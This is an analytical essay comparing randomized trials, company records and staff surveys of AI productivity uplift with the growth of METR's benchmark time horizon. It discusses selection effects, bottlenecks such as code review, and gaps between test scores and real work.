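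An outside analysis gives METR's view some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% elsewhere. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals.

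TFD also made a rough adjustment for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the estimated saving to 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. TFD chose assumptions that favour AI and does not present the figure as a best guess. The figure isn't an upper limit either, because the missing tasks could have had larger gains than any of the submitted tasks.

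One participant told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A few such tasks can largely determine the result. Suppose a developer has one of them and nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 4% of the time. All ten take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of 49%. METR's regression uses the logarithm of each task's time, which gives long and short tasks equal weight, so the estimated saving would be about 23%, or 4% without the long task.

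METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true gain. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But that minority includes the heaviest AI users, and the trial has little data on them.

### Whether the two trials show a trend

In the early-2025 trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. For the returning developers, this ratio was 0.82, which is 31% lower. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but that does not rule out a real change. If the two estimates are independent, combining their errors gives a fall of between 5% and 50%. AI's effect on these developers therefore probably improved.

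This range covers only the random error in each estimate. The first ratio comes from all 16 original developers and the second from the ten who returned. If the six who did not return were the ones AI had slowed most, the average would have improved even if the AI had not changed. If they did not return because they had come to depend on AI, the true improvement is larger than the measured one. METR's interviews support the second explanation, but how those six would have performed in the follow-up is unknown.

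METR had no earlier results for the new developers, so their results cannot show a trend. AI saved them only 4% of their time, which is somewhat surprising. Working on large, old projects had seemed to contribute to the original slowdown, and many of the new developers worked on smaller or newer ones. However, the difference between their 4% and the returning developers' 18% is well within the margin of error.

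METR's time horizon grew much faster than uplift over roughly the same months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, compared with 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a 4.9-fold increase, or 2.3 doublings. Uplift rose from 0.84x to 1.22x, a factor of 1.45 (range 1.05 to 2). Uplift therefore rose by about 18% for each doubling of the horizon, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 35%.

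If uplift had grown in proportion to the horizon, it would have reached about 4.1x, or finishing tasks in about a quarter of the time. The upper end of the interval for the returning developers is 1.61x, so proportional growth is very unlikely for the tasks they submitted, but the trial can't rule it out for the tasks they chose not to submit.

The comparison probably overstates the growth in the horizon. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, three months after the follow-up began, so developers must have done many of the tasks with weaker models. Its horizon is also uncertain. The upper limit of the estimate is more than 20 hours, which METR attributes to limited data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder describes as about the same as older models. The 80% horizon is the more relevant measure if checking and repairing unreliable code slows experienced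 developers.

The change in uplift also reflects more than better models. In early 2025 most participants used an AI editor on one task at a time, whereas later participants could hand whole jobs to agents. The later participants had also had more practice, although the earlier trial found no clear benefit from practice with Cursor. Two estimates with such different tools and participants cannot establish a growth rate. They do suggest that experienced developers got some benefit from better models, because the estimated uplift rose along with benchmark scores.

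### A trial without an AI-free group

METR noted in May 2026 that trials forbidding AI become more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI costs $300, while the same task costs $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without AI. Developers who can't use AI also have to spend 18 more hours on work they would rather avoid.

In February METR had listed several alternatives, such as running short, intensive experiments at higher pay or giving everyone the same task. Another was to assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that nobody could withhold individual tasks. But that design would give people who dislike working without AI even more reason to refuse, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

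METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means it trains an already trained model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

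This figure measures the uplift from replacing one model with another. It does not show how long the job would take without AI, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.84x or 1.22x of the earlier trials. Participants also did not choose the task from their own projects, and its result is a running time that a computer can measure, much as in a benchmark. This design prevents participants from selecting tasks, but it gives up the realism for which METR designed its original trial.

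A speed-up measured this way can also come from a small difference in results, because programs usually get harder to improve once the obvious changes are made. Suppose participants with the older model cut a program's running time from 100 minutes to 60 in the first 4.4 hours, and only to 58 after 8 hours. If participants with the newer model reach 58 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speed-up is 1.8x, even though their program is only 3% faster than the other group's was at that point.

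## Randomized trials in other work and with successive models

Before METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers, most experiments had found large gains, in office work as well as programming. Almost all of them compared people using AI with people without it. A few later studies compared people using different models, which is the only way to see whether the gains grow as benchmark scores rise.

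### The early positive trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server and gave half of them GitHub Copilot. Noy and Zhang (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) gave professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*) analysed trials at three large companies that had given Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest.

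| Trial | Work | Sample | Effect of AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One set programming task | 95 programmers | 56% less time | 2.3x |
| Noy and Zhang | Set writing tasks | 453 professionals | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | 1.7x |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 4,867 developers | 26% more completed tasks | 1.26x |

The company trials had by far the largest sample, but their results varied, and the true gain could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. The programming trials differed too much in their tasks and participants to show a trend over time, so the uplift of only 0.84x in METR's early-2025 trial is not evidence that AI became less helpful.

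Experiments that use short, assigned tasks favour AI. The Economic Innovation Group (2024) points out that researchers write these tasks, and that AI can often complete them with little help from the worker. The instructions contain everything the model needs, and the worker can stop at the first acceptable version. A developer at a company also has to find out what is wanted, fit the new code into the existing code and get it through review.

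Less skilled workers often gained more. Noy and Zhang found this for writers, and MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers in the company trials used Copilot more and benefited more from it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. AI improved everyone's performance, but it helped people with less education substantially more.

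One reason is that AI supplies skills experts already have. If anyone can produce a good memo in 10 minutes with AI, a beginner who needs an hour by hand saves 50 minutes, while an expert who needs 20 saves only 10. *Position* (2026) argues that the pattern can reverse where AI is unreliable, because skilled workers are better at spotting its errors.

### Translators using 13 different models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to work without AI. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each translator first did one task without AI, to test their skill, and then five more that took about ten minutes each. Experienced translators graded the results, and high grades earned a bonus.

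With any of the models, average time fell from 601 to 414 seconds, a 1.45x speedup. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the time by another 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. If training compute grows about 6.1x a year, the rate Merali uses in a later paper, translators would need about 10% less time each year, a 1.11x speedup.

Most of this gain went to slower translators. Tenfold more compute reduced task time by 21.1% for those who had been slower than the median on the first task, but by only 4.9% for the others, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Merali seems to have divided both groups' savings by the same average time, which would exaggerate the percentage gap because the slower group took longer to begin with.

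### Managers, consultants and data analysts

A second experiment used longer and more varied tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts and again used 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included correcting a report on investment in Greece and analysing the results of an experiment. Each task paid $15, or $30 if the work was graded at least 5 out of 7.

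Merali estimates that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, which makes people 1.09 times as fast. The standard error implies a range from 0.5% to 15% for that reduction.

Even this range understates the uncertainty, because Merali treated the group without AI as if it had used a model from November 2022. If all 13 models had saved the same amount of time, the fitted line would still slope downwards, because everyone with AI would be faster than the group assigned to that starting date. Something similar seems to have happened with quality. Grades on analytical and writing tasks rose significantly with the model's release date when the group without AI was included, but among AI users they did not rise with training compute.

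Comparing only AI users avoids this problem. Among them, tenfold more training compute reduced task time by about 6%, but the interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. That is equivalent to a 1.05x speedup per year, with a range from 0.96x to 1.15x. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that better models made these professionals faster.

The paper's most prominent gain, an 81% rise in base earnings per minute from using any AI, is also too high. The 81% comes from dividing the increase by a regression constant that seems to describe one combination of profession and task, instead of by the average for the group without AI. That group averaged $0.98 a minute and AI users averaged $1.47, which is 50% more.

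Even 50% overstates the time saved, because a few very fast workers can greatly raise average earnings per minute. If two people each take 25 minutes to do a $15 task, they each earn $0.60 a minute. If AI lets one finish in 5 minutes but slows the other to 45, their average time stays the same, but their average earnings per minute rise to $1.67. In the experiment, average time fell by only about 6%, which was not statistically significant. Merali's projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years uses the 81% figure, and the same calculation with 50% gives about 14%.

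Merali also compared analytical and writing tasks with "agentic" ones, which required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on analytical and writing tasks and by $0.18 on agentic ones. The yearly time saving was 10.7% for analytical and writing tasks and 4.8% for agentic tasks, though the agentic figure was not significantly different from zero. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the saving was about 10% for both, so the experiment does not show that progress was slower on agentic tasks. It also provides little evidence about today's agents, because participants had only text chatbots with limited tools.

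### Better answers that users did not pass on

Merali also had the models do the analytical and writing tasks alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used, so those with the best models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone.

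The pay scheme only partly explains this. A grade of 6 earned no more than a 5, so participants had no reason to aim above 5. But the average was below 5, and many would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Merali suggests that people lower very good answers towards their own standard. The translators' grades rose with better models, so this is not a general limit on what people can do with AI.

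A model's own performance may also be a poor guide to how well it helps others. In Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues' *CentaurBench* (2026), models either did seven work tasks themselves or wrote advice for a weaker model that did them. The best performer was also the best adviser on only two tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did best without advice. The model receiving advice and the judges were all AI, so people might respond differently.

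### When programmers lost a better model

The shutdown of Anthropic's top models in June 2026 created a natural experiment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and had never used Fable 5.

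Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). The merge rate could hardly have shown a benefit, even if the better model saved users hours, because more than 90% of pull requests were merged anyway. In a sample that Hua examined, 95% had been merged by their own authors.

Hua's count of merged pull requests is more useful, although programmers chose when to switch models. Across six model upgrades in 2026, those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Hua compared only the week before each upgrade with the week after, which gave programmers little time to change how they worked.

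### Yearly rates beside the benchmarks

The table converts these results to yearly rates. Hua's rate is calculated on the assumption that an upgrade represents two months of progress. The table also includes METR's pilot, whose two models, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, came out about four months apart.

| Comparison | Result | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| Merali, translators, by training compute | 12.3% less time per tenfold compute | 1.11x |
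| Merali, other professionals, by release date | 8% less time a year | 1.09x (1.01x to 1.17x) |
| Merali, other professionals, by training compute | 6% less time per tenfold compute | 1.05x (0.96x to 1.15x) |
| Hua, programmers changing models | 2.4% more merged pull requests per upgrade | 1.15x (0.74x to 1.8x) |
| METR's pilot | 1.8x as fast with the newer model | About 6x |

METR's time horizon has grown 6.9x a year for models since 2023. Only METR's pilot, whose task resembled a benchmark, comes close to that rate; speed or output grew far more slowly in the other studies. A 1.09x yearly increase in speed works out to about 3% for each doubling of the horizon. The corresponding figure for the programmers who returned to METR's trial was 18%, but its range of 2% to 35% includes 3%, so the two results are compatible.

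The benefit of AI (uplift minus 1) can grow faster than speed. If speed grew 1.09x a year, the benefit would double in a little over three years from the translators' uplift of 1.45x, but in about nine months from the 1.07x implied by the other professionals' average times. Because the doubling time depends so much on the starting uplift, the rate at which speed improves is easier to compare between trials.

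*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) attributes the unclear economic effects of AI largely to benchmarks whose tasks differ from the ones people do at work. This mismatch would help explain the slow rates in the table, but not the flat grades in Merali's second experiment, where people and models did the same tasks.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Benchmarks can be especially misleading about physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelling part of the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Such models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and experimental troubleshooting.

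Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, far too few to rule out a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They later combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants with AI also finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner.

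Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model was wrong or did not know what to ask it. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, for example. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. More practice with AI might have helped, but participants who used it more did not do better at cell culture.

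### Trials of models that have since been replaced

Trials take months to recruit for, run, grade and write up, so most published trials test models that developers have since replaced. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), the experiment that Peng and colleagues published in February 2023 took place in spring 2022. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8x during a six-month delay.

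The delay can also hide a recent change in how fast uplift is growing. Merali registered what appears to be the second experiment in May 2025 and planned to finish it by the end of July, before coding agents became widely used. Its estimate of 8% a year therefore cannot show whether uplift has grown faster since then.

Newer study designs can shorten the delay. Hua used public records of programmers' work and published within weeks of collecting the data. METR's pilot tested a model less than six months old. Repeating the same task with each major release would show whether the gains were speeding up.

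## Workplace records and self-reported speed-ups

Trials are slow and cover few people, whereas companies already have years of records of programmers' ordinary work, from before they started using AI until long after. Studying these records also avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up trial, because nobody has to give up AI. But the tools weren't assigned at random, so a rise in output after programmers start using AI may have other causes.

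### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and later Claude Code, so conditions for AI were unusually good.

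Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then removed the change among other developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50% and the other developers' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25x.

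The main estimate is 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more. The change when the target was announced was small, which suggests the target alone did little. But everyone received the target on the same day, so its effect cannot be separated from that of other company-wide changes.

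The estimated effect of AI depends heavily on the comparison group. The simplest calculation gives an average gain of 42% after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started, give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may be too strict, because they treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI.

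The records also cannot show whether developers gained from better models or from practice. Output seemed to jump after Anthropic's three new model releases during the period, but He and colleagues found a jump just as large when they tested a made-up release date in August 2025.

### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

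A change in who writes code does not explain it either, because the 246 developers active throughout the period raised their output 2.3x. Managers had the largest proportional gain, 86%, probably because AI let some who had written little code contribute more. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That fits METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown on large, mature projects.

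The target did not include the extra work for reviewers. Total pull requests rose 3.1x while the number of reviewers rose 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse merged changes more often, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but developers do not always reverse code that is hard to maintain.

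Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7x. Part of the spending increase came from developers switching from Cursor, whose cost these figures omit. Because $856 is small beside a developer's monthly salary, the company could still gain from paying 20 times as much for a 1.7x rise in output. An AI provider's revenue can therefore grow many times faster than its customers' productivity without the customers wasting money.

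### From code written to software used

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, from lines of code to released software. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools each developer used. The tools span three generations: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task unattended.

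Developers with no recorded AI use make a poor comparison group because many use AI privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each new user with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
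| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3x |

The gains from autocomplete alone also shrank from one stage to the next, with 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits and 10% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still have to do at each later stage, such as review.

Comparing developers with others from a year earlier counts anything else that changed between the two years as an effect of AI. A developer may also start using a new tool just as a busy project begins. To check for these problems, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and repeated the analysis for coding tools without AI.

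The 30% rise in releases may understate the gain, because a team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many features into each one without publishing more often. The rise was larger with better tools, going from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with unattended agents. If those tools came about three years apart, the gain doubled roughly every two years, far more slowly than METR's time horizon.

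Demirer and colleagues checked whether people used the extra software by examining the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four sites, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users.

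The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved. And these sites do not carry the software companies write for internal use, where coding agents may have had more effect.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company warned that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Most of the increase was recent, as Kwa gives 2.5x for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8x for the first quarter of 2026. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, code output doubled about every three and a half months, close to the rate at which METR's time horizon doubles.

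Kwa estimates what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output, while noting that others at METR disagree. Suppose researchers spent a share *β* of their time on code before AI, and code output has since grown by a factor *M*. If AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives

uplift = *M*^*β*

With half of their time on code, eight times as much code means an uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

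This result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move to other tasks as coding gets faster. In one such case, they spend only 17% of their time coding, so coding has to be 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, so coding only has to be 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91x.

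The quality of the code matters more. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers seem to have written about 1.8 times as many lines for similar work when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for this would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in output to 4.4x and the uplift to about 2x. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more of the increase than this, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

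Staff may also generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a new version of a project's entire statistical analysis just to run a single check. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

The GitHub results are a reason to doubt the square-root rule for converting code to value. The rule would predict a 4.2x uplift from 17.3 times as many lines, but releases rose only 1.3x. Either most of the extra lines added little value, or release counts don't capture much of the value they added.

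### What Anthropic's employees reported

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more productive AI makes them, and the answers rose sixfold in eight months.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 | 2x median, 2.5x mean |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | 4x |
| Some months before October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Informal poll | About 6x |
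| October 2026 | Best internal model | Informal polls and interviews | About 12x |

The February averages come from Todd, the March figure from The Decoder, and the last two from The Indian Express, which reports that the October answers were double those for Mythos 5.

These surveys do not form a consistent series. The number of respondents changed between February and March, and the later figures come from quick polls on the company's Slack. Sources also disagree about whether the 4x is a median or a geometric mean. The choice can matter a lot in small surveys. Another Anthropic system card, discussed in notes by the LessWrong user wunan, gave a median of 2x for heavy users but a mean above 3x.

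Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat below 4x. According to Infobae, METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

### Problems with the surveys

METR suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI speeds up their work by counting tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. For example, one Anthropic engineer said that a person would have needed four years to make 800 bug fixes that Claude delivered in April 2026. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend four years on them.

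METR tried to avoid this problem in its own survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, by asking about the value of their work in three ways as well as about speed. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers in the early-2025 trial had misjudged their speed.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, so those most interested in AI may be overrepresented.

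METR's most detailed criticism of an Anthropic survey is about a different question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objects that only 16 people took part and that the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would therefore have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

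The survey's title and wording also presented it as a way to rule out a dangerous level of ability. Five respondents initially gave answers that implied a higher chance, and Anthropic followed up with them. According to METR's summary of its original review, Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no. These flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, whereas questions about speed tend to make it look more useful, so staff surveys are not always biased in the same direction.

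### Individual gains and the speed of the whole company

Outside researchers have estimated a gain well below the 4x that staff reported. Todd writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated the increase in labour productivity from Mythos Preview at about 1.6x, and that the AI Futures Project had a similar estimate. Todd calculates that 1.6x would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2x, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

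These estimates may have been too low. By October, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's range of about 1.3x to 3x starts at roughly the top of that forecast.

Employees can report a gain of 12x even if their company moves only twice as fast. Suppose eight programmers each write three times as much code with AI, but their two reviewers can check only 1.3 times as much. Each programmer can truthfully report a gain of 3x, while the team ships at most 1.3 times as much. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a similar bottleneck at Anthropic. Employees may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps them most when they report their gains.

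Computing power also limits the company's speed. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule that, if computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is the researchers' uplift raised to the power 0.55. A 12x uplift would then speed up research 3.9x, about twice what METR found.

The same rule can be used in reverse to estimate the uplift from the pace. If the pace would have been about 1.2x without AI, as METR's guess about AI's share implies, AI contributed about 1.7x, which requires an uplift of roughly 2.5x. METR's wider range for the pace gives an uplift of about 1.4x to 4x. The gain is relative to the earlier period, when AI already helped a little, and the exponent is a guess. The result agrees with Kwa's estimate from code output, though Kwa's figure is for the second quarter and AI has improved since.

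### Whether the reports show how fast uplift is growing

Staff reported an uplift of 2x in February and 12x in October. The benefit, measured as uplift minus 1, therefore rose from 1 to 11, doubling every 2.3 months. If staff overstated the benefit by the same factor both times, that rate would not change. With a fivefold overstatement, the true uplift would have risen from 1.2x to 3.2x.

If employees' exaggeration grew over time, the doubling time is wrong. Suppose they overstated the benefit twofold in February and 5.5-fold in October. True uplift would then have risen from 1.5x to 3x, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled every four months. Overstating uplift by a constant amount also distorts the growth rate. If every answer was 0.5 too high, true uplift minus 1 grew 21-fold instead of 11-fold, because correcting the error halves the first value but barely changes the last.

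The bias has probably changed, for several reasons. As AI makes more kinds of work easy, employees take on more tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which inflates their estimates of the speed-up. People who run several agents at once may also find it harder to imagine doing the same work alone. But wider knowledge of METR's early-2025 trial could make employees more cautious in their estimates.

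The outside estimates are too rough to settle the matter. Staff reported about five times the benefit that Greenblatt estimated in the spring (3 compared with 0.6), and about seven times the benefit implied by METR's pace of progress in October (11 compared with 1.5). Between March and October, the benefit doubled about every five months according to the outside figures, and in less than four months according to the staff's.

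METR's survey has a more consistent series, because the same people answered the same question about different dates. They put the value of AI to their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The gain above 1x doubled about every seven months over the first year, but respondents expected the next doubling to take much longer. The first figure depends on their memory of a year earlier, and they may have remembered the old tools as worse than they seemed at the time. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would avoid relying on memory and allow it to check their forecasts.

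## Why test results and economic effects can grow at different rates

In the year to March 2026, the technical workers METR surveyed reported that AI's effect on the value of their work rose from 1.3x to 2x. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. There are several possible explanations for this gap, with different implications for whether and when it will close.

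### Bottlenecks in the rest of the job

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *s* hours for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* hours for the other part, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does half of a one-hour job ten times as fast, the job takes 33 minutes, a speed-up of 1.8x. Even if AI does that half instantly, the speed-up is only 2x.

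| Share of the job AI speeds up | 10x faster | 100x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Productivity gains rise sharply once AI can do almost the whole job. If AI does its share of the work instantly, increasing that share from 50% to 60% raises the speed-up from 2x to 2.5x, while increasing it from 89% to 99% raises the speed-up from about 9x to 100x.

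The formula therefore predicts large gains at single stages of production but small gains in finished output until AI can handle nearly every stage, when output surges. The GitHub data fit the first part of this prediction, with 17.3 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. None of the trials or company records has yet shown the surge in output.

The main weakness of the argument is that it assumes people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In METR's example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, the formula gives a gain of 1.33x when she can make pull requests twice as fast (*k* = 2). But the value of her day rises by a factor of the square root of *k*, or 1.41x, because she produces more pull requests. If she could make them ten times faster, the value would rise 3.2x, compared with 1.8x under the formula, and it would keep rising without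 limit as *k* increased.

Slow work puts a firm limit on fast work only when every unit of fast work needs some of it, as when a person has to review each code change. Even then, a company can relax the requirement. The company that He and colleagues studied accepted a growing share of changes without human review.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Benchmarks may also overstate how much of a job AI can do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has solved them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which.

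The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for inconsistent judgement. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes broke other code or did not solve the problem, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions.

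Maintainer acceptance also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the benchmark at release are included. Acceptance can also rise by fewer points than test scores and still grow by the same factor. If test scores rise from 40% to 70% while acceptance rises from 20% to 35%, acceptance gains 15 points instead of 30, but both grow 1.75x.

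The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard. The acceptance rate can also fail to reflect useful progress. It barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the older model had only quality problems with the newer one, and those are probably easier to fix.

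Tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that some tests, written to verify one particular change, reject other correct solutions. In a small check, METR found this for only one of 27 problems, so it had little effect on the comparison with maintainers.

A gap between performance on tests and on real work can explain slower growth in economic effects only if the gap widens, because a constant proportional gap lowers their level but not their growth rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that even its estimate of Anthropic's progress may be too high, because the AECI measures tasks that are easy to check.

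### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks use tasks closer to what people are paid to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, professionals compare a model's work with an experienced colleague's. When OpenAI launched it in September 2025, the top-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the professionals preferred in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons.

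The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives a far lower estimate. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. GPT-5.2 met this standard on only 2.5% of projects. RLI's briefs leave more for the worker to figure out than GDPval's detailed instructions do, and its projects often require professional design software.

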